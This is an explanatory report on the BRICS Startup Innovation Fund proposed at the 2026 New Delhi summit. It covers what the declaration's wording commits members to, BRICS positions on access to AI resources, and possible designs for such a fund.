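# The proposed BRICS startup fund and India's innovation agenda at the 2026 New Delhi summit

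## BRICS, the New Delhi summit and what its declaration commits members to

The BRICS summit in New Delhi on 12 and 13 September 2026 produced a proposal for a startup fund but did not create the fund. The leaders of the member countries welcomed only "further consideration" of a BRICS Startup Innovation Fund in the New Delhi Declaration, the joint text they adopted on the first day, according to Business Standard's *Brics 2026* (2026).

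India, the host, also promoted a network of incubators (organisations that give new companies space, advice, contacts and sometimes a little money) and a Risk Lab for GIFT City, its international financial centre in Gujarat. The effect of these proposals depends on what kind of group BRICS is and how much its leaders commit to when they approve a joint text.

### Members, partners and the chair

BRICS is a group of large emerging economies named after Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. The first four began to meet in 2006 and held their first leaders' summit in 2009, and South Africa joined in 2011. Egypt, Ethiopia, Iran and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) joined in 2024, and Indonesia in 2025. New India Samachar (2026), an Indian government magazine, says the group has nearly half of the world's population and about 40% of world GDP. The GDP figure is correct only after adjusting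 for differences in price levels between countries.

Sources disagree on whether BRICS has ten members or eleven, and the difference is Saudi Arabia. Карпенко (2026), in *Страны БРИКС предложили создать фонд для поддержки стартапов и инноваций*, a report for the Russian state outlet Vesti, listed ten countries without Saudi Arabia, as did Defence24's *BRICS summit reveals fault lines over Middle East* (2026). Peduzzi (2026), in *Brics*, a report for Brazil's public news agency, included it, and New India Samachar also counts eleven. BRICS leaders invited Saudi Arabia in 2023 along with the countries that joined in 2024, but it did not clearly confirm in public that it had joined. Its membership matters to the proposed fund, which would depend on voluntary contributions, because Saudi Arabia has one of the largest state investment funds in the world.

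Ten more states are partner countries: Belarus, Bolivia, Cuba, Kazakhstan, Malaysia, Nigeria, Thailand, Uganda, Uzbekistan and Vietnam. They attend summits and join some of the practical work. But the declaration opens with the words "We, the Leaders of BRICS countries" (El Ciudadano, *BRICS New Delhi Declaration 2026 (Full version english)*, 2026), and in it the leaders thank the partners for their contributions and encourage them to do more.

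BRICS has no founding treaty. Members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a joint declaration, as The Pioneer's *BRICS adopts New Delhi Declaration as Modi seeks stronger Global South role* (2026) explains. Consensus is hard to reach on wars and fairly easy on startups. A government that does not intend to pay into a fund has little reason to veto a sentence about considering one. The declaration does not show which members wanted more and which would have accepted less.

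The BRICS chair passes to a different member each year. That country chooses the theme, hosts the summit and runs many lower-level meetings. The think tank India Foundation counts more than 20 at ministerial level alone, and in 2026 the leaders put the total for India's year at over four hundred meetings and engagements in thirty cities. China takes over for 2027. *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the leaders declared full support for China's presidency and for a 19th summit there. From January, India, the country that most wanted the fund, will therefore no longer set the agenda on which the fund would have to appear.

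### What a declaration binds anyone to

The BRICS Think Tanks Council's *Summit Declarations* defines a BRICS declaration as a formal, consensus-based document that the heads of state or government issue jointly at the end of their annual summit, setting out shared positions, collective commitments and priorities for cooperation. The commitments are political. Unlike a treaty, which binds states under international law, usually after each has ratified it at home, a declaration needs no ratification and no court can enforce it. Brazil or Egypt, for example, would breach no legal obligation under the declaration if it never put money into a startup fund.

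When BRICS members want firm obligations, they sign a separate agreement. India's previous summit as chair, in 2021, also ended with a "New Delhi Declaration", and *India's 2026 BRICS presidency*, by the Indian think tank CSEP, lists a signed agreement on sharing remote-sensing satellites among that year's achievements. India also proposed a BRICS platform for open-source public software that year, but members had signed no comparable agreement for it at the time. The group's two financial institutions also began with signed agreements, in 2014. They are the New Development Bank, to which the five founding members contributed equal capital, and a $100 billion reserve arrangement for members that run short of foreign currency. No such agreement accompanied the startup fund in September 2026.

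A declaration still gives ministers and officials a mandate to keep working on a subject, and agreed wording to cite when their counterparts in another member country are reluctant. After the 2025 summit in Rio de Janeiro, the members' ministers reaffirmed in a joint media statement their commitment to carrying out the leaders' decisions, including a statement on the global governance of AI (BRICS, 2025).

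IMPRI, an Indian research institute, counted 126 commitments from the Rio summit but found no mechanism to monitor them. It suggested an implementation dashboard under the "sherpas", the officials who prepare summits for their leaders. In New Delhi, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, also asked for a mechanism to stop initiatives losing momentum each time the presidency changes. He proposed a secure digital repository that would record the responsible authority, timeframe and progress for every decision. IANS's *New Delhi Declaration gives clear direction to shared resolve* (2026) reports that he told the other leaders it was now "our responsibility to convert these resolutions into concrete results". The startup fund would be a good first entry in the repository, because it has a name and a purpose but the leaders set no date for it.

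### How to read the verbs

The declaration has 140 paragraphs, according to Sputnik Türkiye's *140 maddelik BRICS sonuç bildirgesinin tam metni* (2026), and what it commits members to depends mostly on the verbs. BRICS publishes no definitions of these verbs, but ordinary diplomatic usage ranks them roughly, from deciding to create something at the strongest to politely acknowledging it at the weakest.

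The startup examples in the table come from Business Standard's report. The research repository and the university ranking come from Hindustan Times' *Brics nations to explore new university ranking system, back start-ups* (2026). The remaining examples come from the Chinese translation of the declaration released by the state news agency Xinhua (新华社), *金砖国家领导人第十八次会晤新德里宣言（全文）* (2026).

| Wording | Example from the declaration | What a member takes on |
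|---|---|---|
| Establish, set up | A common digital repository for research | A joint decision to create something, which someone must still build and pay for |
| Welcome the establishment of | The BRICS Incubator Network | Recognition that a thing exists or has begun; no new duty |
| Agree to foster | Entrepreneurship and startup-led innovation | A shared aim that each government pursues in its own way |
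| Support | Ethiopia's and Iran's applications to join the World Trade Organization | Diplomatic backing |
| Explore; further consideration of | A university ranking; the BRICS Startup Innovation Fund | More talks, with freedom to drop the idea |
| Take note of | A South African and Brazilian proposal for an international panel on inequality | Acknowledgement that someone has proposed it |

"Welcome" needs the most care, because its force depends on the noun that follows. The leaders used it once, in a sentence that welcomed the "establishment" of the incubator network but only the "further consideration" of the fund, so a reader in a hurry can easily think the two have the same standing. Even the top row of the table is a weaker commitment than it seems, because a decision to set something up can go unimplemented for years if it has no budget or responsible office.

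Press reports tend to place measures too high on this scale. Business Standard's headline describes the declaration as backing a startup fund, but the article accurately quotes the weaker phrase. Vesti's headline attributes the fund proposal to the BRICS countries together, but the report quotes Modi as saying "we have proposed", and "we" may mean India. Hindustan Times' "set up" is a reporter's summary, so the repository's place in the top row is provisional.

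### India's year in the chair

India took the BRICS chair for the fourth time on 1 January 2026. Its theme was "Building for Resilience, Innovation, Cooperation and Sustainability", and the startup measures fall under innovation.

BRICS foreign ministers met in New Delhi on 14 and 15 May but could not agree on a joint statement, for reasons unrelated to startups. Two members, Iran and the UAE, were on opposite sides of a war. Iran had launched about 550 ballistic missiles and more than 2,000 drones towards the UAE during the fighting, according to Defence24. On the first day of the meeting, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, called on BRICS to condemn the United States and Israel, and accused the UAE of taking a direct part in the attack on his country. In place of a joint statement, India published a *Chair’s Statement and Outcome Document at BRICS Foreign Ministers’ Meeting* (2026),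 which a host can issue as its own account of a meeting when members cannot agree on a common one.

India recorded "differing views among some members" on the Middle East in paragraph 21 of the May document, and noted that they had expressed "their respective national positions". In paragraph 9, the ministers recognised "the Chair's focus" on, among other things, a vibrant startup ecosystem and easier access to finance for small firms. The other members thus acknowledged startups as India's priority.

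On 28 August, News Today's *Startup fund, digital agriculture among key BRICS outcomes* (2026) reported that India's chairship had resulted in 20 major initiatives across innovation, agriculture, health, energy, trade and security. It called the Digital Agriculture Network "new" and the Startup Innovation Fund "proposed". The fund was still a proposal when the summit ended two weeks later.

The leaders met at the Bharat Mandapam convention centre on 12 September. The Hitavada's *BRICS adopts New Delhi Declaration with consensus* (2026) reports that talks on the text continued until the last minute because Iran and the UAE had both hardened their positions, and that it took a series of back-channel negotiations to get them to agree. In paragraph 28, the leaders express deep concern about the Middle East, reaffirm their respective national positions and call for maximum restraint. This wording,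 which made a joint statement possible, is close to what India had used in May to explain why there was none. A text that has to pass this way will contain many sentences that each government can interpret as it likes. On 13 September, at a session with invited countries, Modi presented the fund as a way to bring scalable innovations into use, and still called it "proposed".

### Startup finance and AI resources

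Business Standard reports that the leaders recognised a need to catalyse finance for both early-stage and growth-stage startups. A startup is a young company that tries to grow quickly, usually through a new product or technology, and often spends more than it earns. At the early stage it has an idea and perhaps a prototype and a few customers. It needs small sums and will probably fail. At the growth stage the product sells, and the company needs far more money to hire, build and enter new markets. Companies at the two stages compete for the same money, and a sum that would fund a hundred early-stage companies for a year may pay for only one or two expansions.

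Banks seldom lend to such companies, which lack steady income and have little to offer as security. Venture capital fills part of the gap. A venture capital fund collects money from investors such as pension funds, rich families and governments, and buys shares in a number of startups. It hopes to sell those shares at a profit some years later, when another company buys the startup or it lists on a stock exchange. Most investments return little, so the few successes have to make up for the rest. Fund managers therefore look for companies that could become very large, and a useful business with a modest market may not interest them.

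A fund of funds invests in venture capital funds, which then choose the companies. Suppose, with invented figures, that governments put $100 million into one. Its manager commits $10 million to each of ten venture funds, on condition that each raises another $30 million elsewhere. That makes $400 million for startups, before two layers of management fees. The governments have brought in $300 million from other sources and avoided picking companies themselves, which officials often do badly. They have also given up most of their say over where the money goes. If the ten venture fund managers prefer food delivery in Mumbai to language software in Addis Ababa, the governments have few ways to redirect the money unless conditions were written into the contracts at the start.

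In the same declaration, the leaders voiced concern about access to AI resources, meaning what a person or company needs to build or use AI. One is compute, the processing power for training and running AI models, usually measured in hours of use of specialised chips called GPUs. A company also needs a model, and can either pay a provider to use one or take an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. It needs data to adapt the model to its own task and check the results, and good data are scarce for many languages and trades in BRICS countries. It also needs skilled people and the money to pay for all of this.

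The test for each of India's measures is whether it would give more computing, models, data, skills or money to people in member countries who now lack them. A meeting of founders may eventually lead to that, but much less directly than providing time on a GPU. It also matters how a measure is funded and which countries' companies could use the money, since a scheme that India pays for and only Indian companies can use does not help an engineer in Ethiopia.

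## What the declaration says about access to AI

According to Zhang, the BRICS leaders recognised in New Delhi that AI presents "immense opportunities to stimulate economic growth and sustainable development for all". "Recognise" is a weaker verb than "support" or "agree to foster". It expresses a shared belief but doesn't commit any government to spending on AI. The words "for all" include everyone as a beneficiary, but the sentence doesn't make anyone responsible for providing computing, models, data or money.

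The foreign ministers had made almost the same point in May. According to The Mainstream's *BRICS outlines major digital strategy focused on AI, cybersecurity and connectivity*, they linked AI to growth and sustainable development and stressed international cooperation to make AI resources more accessible. Diplomats often reuse wording from earlier texts to avoid negotiating it again. The members' quarrel that month was about the Middle East, so the AI passage was probably uncontroversial.

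The wording may have been uncontroversial partly because "more accessible" can mean several things. A hospital in Jakarta that wants software to summarise patient notes in Indonesian might find that GPU time costs too much, that the best model is not sold in Indonesia, that nobody has collected suitable medical records, or that none of its staff can install and check the system. A subsidy would solve the first problem. The second would require a decision by a foreign company or government, the third new rules on sharing health data, and the fourth training. Ministers can all favour accessible AI resources without agreeing on which of these problems to tackle or who should pay.

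The provisions on access to AI are only loosely linked to the startup measures. The May text also covered startups' access to finance, technology and skills, which AI companies also need. But the leaders' reported wording in September, about finance for early-stage and growth-stage startups, applies to companies of every kind. AI companies would have no special claim on the proposed fund unless its founders later reserved a share for AI.

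The leaders used much stronger language about sanctions. In paragraph 22 of the text that Xinhua carries, they condemn unilateral coercive measures that break international law, argue that these deepen the digital divide, and call for their removal. They single out economic sanctions and secondary sanctions, which penalise companies in third countries for dealing with a sanctioned country. Iran and Russia have the most obvious interest in this paragraph. China has a similar complaint about American export controls on advanced chips, which the US government defends as national security measures, but the paragraph does not mention them.

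The demand in paragraph 22 is mainly for governments outside BRICS to meet, so most members give up nothing by making it. Lifting sanctions could let an Iranian laboratory buy cloud computing that it cannot legally buy now, but would do little for an Ethiopian laboratory that can legally buy the service but cannot afford it.

South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa, went further in his remarks at the summit. Xinhua's *South Africa calls for inclusive BRICS AI framework* (2026) reports that he proposed that BRICS establish an international mechanism for the independent scientific evaluation of AI, along with mandatory reporting of serious incidents, human control, and safeguards that become stricter as AI grows more capable. He also called for "simultaneous investment in sovereign AI capacity" for developing economies. "Sovereign" capacity usually means computing, models and skills under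 a country's own control, so that a foreign supplier cannot cut off access.

Ramaphosa tied safety to access. A country without its own experts and computing has to take a developer's word for what a model can do, and an evaluation body it takes part in could give it better information. But evaluation is much cheaper than building national AI capacity, and members could easily adopt the evaluation part of his proposal and postpone the investment. He gave no figure for the investment in the remarks Xinhua quotes.

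### The Rio statement of 2025

The fullest account of what BRICS governments want from AI is the Leaders' Statement on the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence, adopted at the previous summit in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025. In paragraph 4 of their main declaration that year, the leaders stressed the importance of this statement, a framework on climate finance, and a partnership against diseases linked to poverty. BRICS foreign ministers committed to implementing the AI statement in May 2026, according to NDTV.

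The leaders said that AI technologies should be available on fair, equitable and inclusive terms. According to D'Auria's summary, written for Brazil's BRICS presidency, all countries have a right to benefit from, develop and use AI, whatever their stage of economic development. This right could be read narrowly, to mean that no country may prevent another from building or buying AI, or more widely, to mean that countries lacking AI are owed help. The leaders did not make any particular government or company responsible for providing that help, so the narrower reading has more practical content. It also suits China, which faces restrictions on the chips it can buy and would be an obvious candidate to pay under the wider reading.

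Cardoso (2025) reported in *BRICS calls for open source for technology in a statement on AI* that the leaders also backed open-source AI and the global sharing of technology and knowledge. Software is open source when its licence lets anyone use, study, change and pass on the code. Sharing it costs very little because copying is almost free. Once a developer publishes a model, companies in Brazil, Egypt and Uganda can all download it.

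Companies that use open-source models still need computing power to run them. Many models called open source are only open-weight, and their developers keep the training data private. A company can adapt such a model to its own task, but it cannot rebuild the model or fully check what data it was trained on. In the Rio statement, the leaders also called for protection against excessive data collection and mechanisms for fair payment when AI developers use other people's material. These demands partly conflict with free sharing. A newspaper in São Paulo would welcome payment for its archive, but a small startup that wants to train a Portuguese-language model on that archive might not be able to afford it.

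The statement addresses the shortage of skills mainly through capacity building, a term that covers training for engineers and officials, support for universities and regulators, and sometimes equipment. BRICS leaders wanted capacity building to be part of international cooperation centred on the United Nations. They also wanted AI governance to address the needs of all countries, "especially those of the Global South", to operate under national regulatory frameworks, and to respect sovereignty.

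BRICS members have a practical reason to prefer the UN, because each has a seat and a vote in the General Assembly, while the G7 and the OECD, which wrote influential AI principles, consist mostly of rich countries. The Assembly cannot, however, order a company to sell chips or lower its prices. A stronger UN would give Ethiopia more say over the rules for AI, but Ethiopia would get more computing power only if member states or companies paid for it.

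The emphasis on sovereignty also limits how much the group can do to widen access to AI. If each government keeps full control over its data and its AI rules, members cannot easily pool medical records or crop images to train a shared model. They would need a further agreement on privacy, payment and permitted uses.

The 2026 wording shifts the emphasis a little. The leaders in Rio called AI a "milestone opportunity" for a more equitable future, and most of their statement concerned who should govern it and on what principles. In the line that Zhang reports from New Delhi, economic growth comes first. The ministers in May also used the phrase "AI resources", while the Brazilian summary from 2025 used "technologies". Access to resources is a larger demand, because it suggests the means to build a product, whereas a hospital can get access to a technology by subscribing to a finished product.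 The phrase "AI resources" probably came from India, which had used it at another summit three months earlier.

### The AI Impact Summit

India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. It was the latest in a series of international AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, and it had no formal connection to BRICS. Its declaration is also known as a New Delhi Declaration and is easily confused with the BRICS text of September.

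Participants at the 2026 AI Impact Summit organised their cooperation around seven "chakras", or pillars, one of which was "democratizing AI resources". The other six covered human capital, social empowerment, trustworthy systems, energy efficiency, the use of AI in science, and economic growth. According to *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* on Vikaspedia, an Indian government information site, 91 countries and international organisations endorsed the declaration, including the United States and China.

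The participants took note of a voluntary, non-binding Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, meant to promote access to basic AI resources and support innovation suited to local needs. Because they only took note of it, even governments that endorsed the declaration did not promise to apply the charter. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* also describes the principles of the whole declaration as voluntary.

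At the summit, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global fund to build basic AI capacity in developing countries, with a target of $3 billion. The declaration contains no pledges to such a fund.

In May, the BRICS foreign ministers welcomed the February summit. Unlike a BRICS meeting, the summit included the United States, whose companies design most of the advanced chips used for AI and sell many of the strongest models. That was an advantage for access to AI, because a promise about access matters more when the governments of the main suppliers make it. But the American delegation also used the summit to reject global governance of AI, so its endorsement of a voluntary text is probably weak evidence of what the United States would share.

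### China's offers

China hosts its own annual World AI Conference in Shanghai, which combines a trade fair with talks on governance. At the 2025 conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as the likely headquarters. A year earlier, China had sponsored a UN General Assembly resolution on international cooperation in AI capacity building, which passed by consensus with more than 140 co-sponsors. It has also set up a China-BRICS centre for AI development and cooperation, which President Xi Jinping presented to the other leaders at their 2024 summit in Kazan.

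Xi promoted China's approach again in New Delhi, as the headline of BISEP's *Xi pitches AI vision at BRICS summit as China competes with U.S* indicates. Ramaphosa endorsed it, according to Patel's *Ramaphosa Backs China's Brics AI plan, warns against risks* (2026). China Daily's *BRICS pivotal in formulating AI rules* (2026), published at the start of the summit's second day, listed closing the development gap and the digital divide among the group's main tasks.

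*Greater BRICS AI Cooperation from a Global South Perspective* (Jiang, 2026), a report that Fudan University in Shanghai prepared for the 2026 World AI Conference, gives a franker account of why countries want this cooperation. It lists three motives: upgrading industry, gaining influence over the world's discussion of AI, and security, which Jiang explains as escaping developed countries' technological restraints and their monopoly on rules.

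Only the economic motive is directly about access for people who lack it. A shared position on AI rules could raise the standing of China and other members without giving anyone in Africa more GPU time. The security motive could still improve access in practice. If Chinese companies want customers and allies outside the American supply chain, they have a reason to offer chips, cloud services and training on good terms. Recipients would then have an alternative to American suppliers, but might come to depend on Chinese ones.

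### Where India and China agree and compete

Both governments want developing countries to have a larger role in AI, and both object when a powerful country uses technology as leverage. Modi warned against the "weaponisation" of technology on 13 September. He had made a similar argument at the Rio summit, where he asked for secure supply chains in critical minerals and technology and said that no country should use them "for its own selfish gain or as a weapon against others", according to PMIndia's *PM's statement during the BRICS session*.

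Chinese officials could apply those words to American chip controls. In the summer of 2025, Indian carmakers were worried about Chinese controls. China had begun that April to require export licences for several rare earths and the magnets made from them, and the carmakers were running short of parts. Modi named no country, so his warning covers both countries' controls. China and India can both support it while each regards the other, or the other's partners, as part of the problem.

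India and China also differ over what BRICS is for. Chatham House's *The India–China reset will continue at the BRICS summit* (2026), published four days before the leaders met, predicted that this disagreement would persist even as relations between the two countries continued to improve. Under its policy of strategic autonomy, India works with rival powers and avoids a permanent place in either camp. In the same week as its AI summit in February, India joined Pax Silica, an American-led arrangement to secure supply chains for chips, minerals and AI. India would find it hard to treat BRICS as a way to avoid American technology while negotiating for more of it.

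The rivalry affects which institutions a third country would have to deal with. India conducts its AI diplomacy through the Impact Summit and its charter, while China has the Shanghai conference, its proposed world organisation and the BRICS centre. An official in Addis Ababa might gain from two governments competing to offer training and computing, but she might also spend much of the year at overlapping meetings. Competition helps her if it leads to offers she can compare, each with a price and a start date.

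Open models somewhat reduce the trust governments need in each other to share AI. In January 2025 India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that India would host the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek on Indian servers to keep users' data in the country. India could do this without joining a Chinese institution or signing an agreement with Beijing, because DeepSeek had published the models for anyone to download. A joint startup fund would require far more trust, since each government would have to let its money go to the other's companies.

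Access to AI is also unequal within BRICS. In their joint statement, the academies at the BRICS Science Academies Forum (2026) observed that AI capability "remains concentrated in a few countries and firms", which deepens the digital divide. China is clearly one of those countries, with leading AI developers and a domestic chip industry, while several other members have neither. China could provide fellow members with some of the fair access that the leaders seek for the Global South, without waiting for anyone outside the group.

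### The parliaments' call and the case against such commitments

The subject came up again on 27 October, when presiding officers and other representatives of ten BRICS parliaments met in New Delhi. IANS's *BRICS meet backs agenda for sustainable growth, equitable access to AI* (2026) reports that they issued a joint statement supporting equitable access to AI for the Global South and the use of digital technology to address developing countries' problems. They linked these aims to the UN's 2030 development goals and called eradicating poverty the greatest global challenge.

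In most member countries, parliament approves the budget and passes the laws on data and investment that cross-border AI projects would need. But a speaker's signature on a joint statement does not commit parliament to vote for anything. The October text adds to the number of bodies on record in favour of equitable access, though funding in a national budget would be better evidence that one of them intends to pay for it.

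Marília Maciel, a digital policy researcher, made a serious case against commitments of this kind in her criticism of the AI Impact Summit. According to Digital Watch's *The New Delhi AI Summit between inclusion and fragmentation*, she argues that India broadened the debate but that many of its priorities ended up in working groups and voluntary initiatives. In her view, new charters, coalitions and platforms risked duplication in an already crowded field, and there was little follow-through from earlier summits. She saw the cautious, non-binding language as a retreat from even modest collective ambition, and found that the main UN processes on digital cooperation and AI had been largely sidelined.

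BRICS members want the UN at the centre of AI governance, and the UN already has a scientific panel on AI, yet China has proposed a separate world organisation and South Africa a separate evaluation mechanism. Officials from smaller countries have to divide their time among all these initiatives. A government that has signed several texts on equitable access can point to them when critics ask what it has done, and may feel less pressure to pay for computing or training.

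A defender of voluntary declarations can answer that the United States and China were unlikely to sign a treaty obliging them to share AI resources. Both joined this declaration because its wording was voluntary. Non-binding texts also sometimes lead to new institutions. In September 2024 UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, which has no legal force, and agreed in it to create an international scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance. The General Assembly established both in August 2025.

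That is good evidence that voluntary commitments can matter, but it depends on how specific they are. The compact named two bodies and where the decision on them would be taken, which gave diplomats a definite proposal to negotiate. Its provisions on funding AI capacity have moved more slowly, and Guterres was still appealing for a fund in February 2026. Governments set up expert panels more readily than they pay for data centres in other countries. On this record, Ramaphosa's evaluation mechanism has a fair chance, because it is a definite proposal and would be fairly cheap. His call for investment in developing countries' own AI capacity would do more for access, but it still needs a specific sum and a government willing to pay it.

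## The proposed BRICS Startup Innovation Fund

No government appears to have named an amount for the startup fund, or for the investment in AI capacity that Ramaphosa called for. The fund is still the most direct of India's proposals, because an AI company can spend money on computing, data or staff. Who would benefit, and how much, depends on terms that BRICS members have mostly not settled.

### What the leaders agreed to consider

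In the declaration, as quoted by Business Standard, the leaders welcomed "further consideration of a Brics Startup Innovation Fund" and described the fund "as a potential mechanism to catalyse startups for innovation-led growth". "Further" implies that officials had begun but not finished discussing the idea, and "potential" leaves members free to choose another mechanism or none. In development finance, "catalyse" usually means using a little public money to attract more private money, so the drafters probably did not expect governments to provide all the money.

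According to Business Standard, the fund would address financing gaps at different stages of a startup's growth by encouraging public and private investors to contribute "on a voluntary basis". Those gaps differ between countries. A founder in Addis Ababa may find nobody to fund a prototype. A founder in São Paulo would have a better chance of finding that first investor, but Azevedo (2026) writes in *Fundo do Brics para startups pode abrir nova rota de capital*, an article for the Brazilian startup news site Startupi, that Brazilian founders still run short of capital at the advanced stages and have to look for it abroad.

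If contributions were voluntary, each government would prefer that the others pay first, particularly if its companies could apply whether or not it contributed. The founders of the New Development Bank took equal shares of its capital, so each knew what the others owed. Officials planning a voluntary fund would not know its size until governments made their pledges.

Modi said on 13 September that "we have proposed" the fund, which was consistent with the declaration. He used a stronger verb for another measure the same day, telling the closing session that "We have agreed on a BRICS Integrated Early Warning System" for infectious diseases, according to Free Press Journal's *PM Modi Warns Against Weaponisation Of Technology, Calls For Inclusive Growth* (2026).

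Headline writers described the proposal less carefully. The Russian state news agency RIA Novosti, like Vesti, attributed it to the BRICS countries as a group. The subheading of Business Standard's *Brics bets on AI, startups as India pushes innovation-led growth agenda* (2026) describes the summit as committing to "a proposed startup fund", which is unclear, while the article more accurately reports that the leaders "floated" one. Azevedo's subtitle describes the idea as "announced" in New Delhi. A founder who read only these lines could reasonably have thought the fund was already open to applications.

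### How the idea reached the declaration

BRICS officials had worked on startups for years before anyone proposed a joint fund, mostly by connecting people and sharing information. According to the BRICS innovation plan for 2025 to 2030, the working group on innovation and entrepreneurship had met only six times, most recently online in April 2023, and had to postpone a meeting planned for Kazan in 2024. In September 2024, science ministers meeting in Russia stressed the need to further develop technology transfer and iBRICS, a network of science parks and incubators.

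In January 2025, Startup India, the Indian government's startup programme, proposed attracting investors through a shared website about the startup scene in each member country. According to its *BRICS Startup Forum 2025 Concept Note* (2025), founders would use the site to find opportunities abroad, while investors would see "the strength and the capacity of BRICS countries" and, its planners hoped, decide to invest. Such a site is cheap and would help if investors are staying away for lack of information, but not if they are staying away because they cannot get their money out of a country.

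Later that year, under Brazil's chairmanship, BRICS industry ministers treated startups largely as a matter of skills. Their declaration listed the BRICS Startup Forum among the channels for cooperation on human resources. They also commended the leaders' 2024 decision at Kazan to create seven working groups under the Partnership on New Industrial Revolution (PartNIR), the BRICS programme for industrial cooperation.

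Finance became more prominent during India's year as chair. In May 2026 the foreign ministers called for better access to finance, without naming an instrument to provide it, and welcomed the launch of a BRICS Startup Knowledge Hub, as The Mainstream reported. The industry ministers met in Jaipur in the first week of August. ANI's *BRICS Industry Ministers Meet in Jaipur Adopts Declaration* (2026) reports that India's commerce minister, Piyush Goyal, told them that officials had finalised an action plan on "innovation-led growth by Startups".

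The clearest attribution of the fund to India is in getmarks.app's *10th BRICS Industry Ministers’ Meeting under India’s BRICS Chairship 2026*, a summary for Indian civil service exam candidates, which lists the fund and the incubator network as India's proposals at Jaipur. The source is weak and cites no document for this, but the attribution fits Modi's "we have proposed" and India's general enthusiasm for the subject.

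The phrase "innovation-led growth" appears in both the title of the Jaipur action plan and the leaders' sentence on the fund, so the sentence probably came from the industry ministers. BRICS finance ministers and central bank governors, who meet separately, have far more say over whether a government can put money into a joint fund. An industry ministry can write an action plan for startups but may still need the treasury's consent to fund it.

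On 22 August India asked for more BRICS cooperation on innovation financing, this time as part of science and technology policy, along with frontier technologies and the movement of skilled people (webindia123's *India calls for deeper BRICS cooperation in frontier technologies, innovation financing* (2026)).

The idea became more specific between January 2025 and September 2026, moving from a website for investors to a named fund, but the members' commitment to pay for it hardly changed. Governments do not normally publish drafts of BRICS declarations, so it is unclear whether India unsuccessfully asked the leaders to establish the fund or never expected them to do more than consider it.

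India's Press Information Bureau (PIB (2026)) reported that trade ministers in Jaipur had also agreed on guiding principles for lending to micro, small and medium-sized enterprises, to close the gap in trade finance. Such loans would suit a textile exporter with signed orders and a factory to offer as security, but a new AI company with neither would usually need equity investment or a grant.

### What members still have to settle

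Bahia Notícias' *BRICS aposta em rede de incubadoras e discute fundo de apoio* reported that members had not set up the fund by the end of the summit, and that its size, sources of money and criteria for access were still under discussion. The Brazilian outlet covered the meeting at the Indian government's invitation.

The fund's size and its contributors depend on each other. One or two governments could pay for a $20 million fund, which could run a pilot with a few dozen small investments. A $1 billion fund could take part in the growth-stage deals that Azevedo finds lacking in Brazil, but it would probably need money from China, the UAE or large private investors. These contributors would expect a say in how the fund works, so it makes little sense for members to fix the rules before finding the money.

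Members also have to choose a manager. A development bank would give governments some assurance about procedures and oversight, but few development bankers have much experience buying shares in companies with no revenue. A private venture firm would know that business better, but members would have to agree which country's firm to trust. The fund's legal seat, the country under whose law it operates, determines its taxes, the courts that hear disputes and the sanctions rules its staff must obey. GIFT City would be an obvious Indian candidate for the seat, though the leaders did not link it to the fund in the sentence Business Standard quotes.

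The choice of currency is just as awkward. Dollars are easy to invest almost anywhere but would leave the fund exposed to American sanctions. Yuan or rupees would reduce that exposure, but a startup in Brazil would have to exchange them before paying its staff.

Eligibility could range from companies in contributing countries to companies anywhere in the developing world. Azevedo describes a fund for entrepreneurs in BRICS members and partner countries, about twenty in all. Modi wants the wider Global South to benefit from solutions that BRICS develops, according to Free Press Journal, but a company in Kenya could use a product the fund had supported without being eligible for funding itself. Members would also have to decide what counts as a company from a given country. Many Indian founders have registered their parent companies in Singapore or the US state of Delaware, where foreign investors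 know the law, so a rule based on registration would exclude some companies whose engineers all work in Bengaluru.

It is unclear whether AI is a priority. Azevedo writes that India's presidency wanted the mechanism to encourage work in AI, digital infrastructure, health, clean energy, and urban and climate problems. He does not say when or where Indian officials stated this, and the leaders named no sector in the quoted sentence. Even if his account is right, AI would be one of five broad fields. An "AI" label also would not reliably identify AI companies, since a company that reads chest scans with a neural network could apply under health, and many companies would add "AI" to their applications if it improved their chances.

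### Pooled money, a fund of funds or national budgets

The leaders did not choose a design for the fund. A single pooled fund would match the name most closely. Members would set it up by signing an agreement or registering a company, and each contributor would promise a sum. They would appoint a manager and a committee to approve investments. The manager would collect the promised money in instalments over perhaps five years, look for startups across the member countries and buy shares in them. Some years later, the manager would sell the shares in the companies that had done well and pay the proceeds to the contributors.

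In a pooled fund, all contributors share every gain and loss. Brazilian public money might go to an Indonesian company in a year when no Brazilian firm receives anything. Pooling could therefore help countries with little money of their own, but it might also lead a finance ministry to refuse to join. The European Space Agency handles a similar tension through "geographic return", placing contracts in each member state roughly in proportion to that state's contributions. A BRICS fund could copy this rule to reassure contributors, but Ethiopia, which could contribute very little, would then receive very little.

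If the fund were a fund of funds, its manager would invite venture capital firms to apply, check their records and commit money to some of them. Governments could then use firms that already know markets such as Cairo or Johannesburg. But a country with almost no venture funds would have few or no applicants, so the money would go to places that already have a venture capital industry.

With coordinated national funds, governments would agree on a theme, a timetable and common rules, but there would be no joint account. For example, an Indian company and a South African company would apply together, experts would assess their project, and each government would pay only its own company. BRICS already finances joint research and innovation in roughly this way. The organisers of the BRICS Science, Technology and Innovation (STI) Framework Programme listed national funding bodies from seven members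 for their 2025 innovation call: Brazil, China, Egypt, India, Iran, Russia and South Africa. Ethiopia, Indonesia and the UAE had none on the list.

National agencies can start quickly because they already have staff and budgets. The innovation agency Finep is one of the two Brazilian bodies in the 2025 call, and Startup India describes it and the development bank BNDES as key sources of credit and project finance for innovation in Brazil. However, if an Ethiopian company finds a good Brazilian partner but Ethiopia has no agency in the scheme, only the Brazilian half of the project gets money.

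Of these designs, coordinated national funds best fit the words "on a voluntary basis", since each government could decide every year how much to spend and on whom. They would also be the easiest to set up without a treaty, which makes them the most likely first step. But they would do the least for people in member countries with small budgets, who have the most trouble getting AI resources now.

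### What $100 million could buy

The figures in this example are invented and rounded. Suppose contributors put $100 million into a pooled fund that lasts ten years, and its manager charges 2% of that sum every year. After $20 million in fees, $80 million is left for startups. The manager invests half of this in 80 companies, at $500,000 each, and then invests the other half in the ten of them that do best, at $4 million each.

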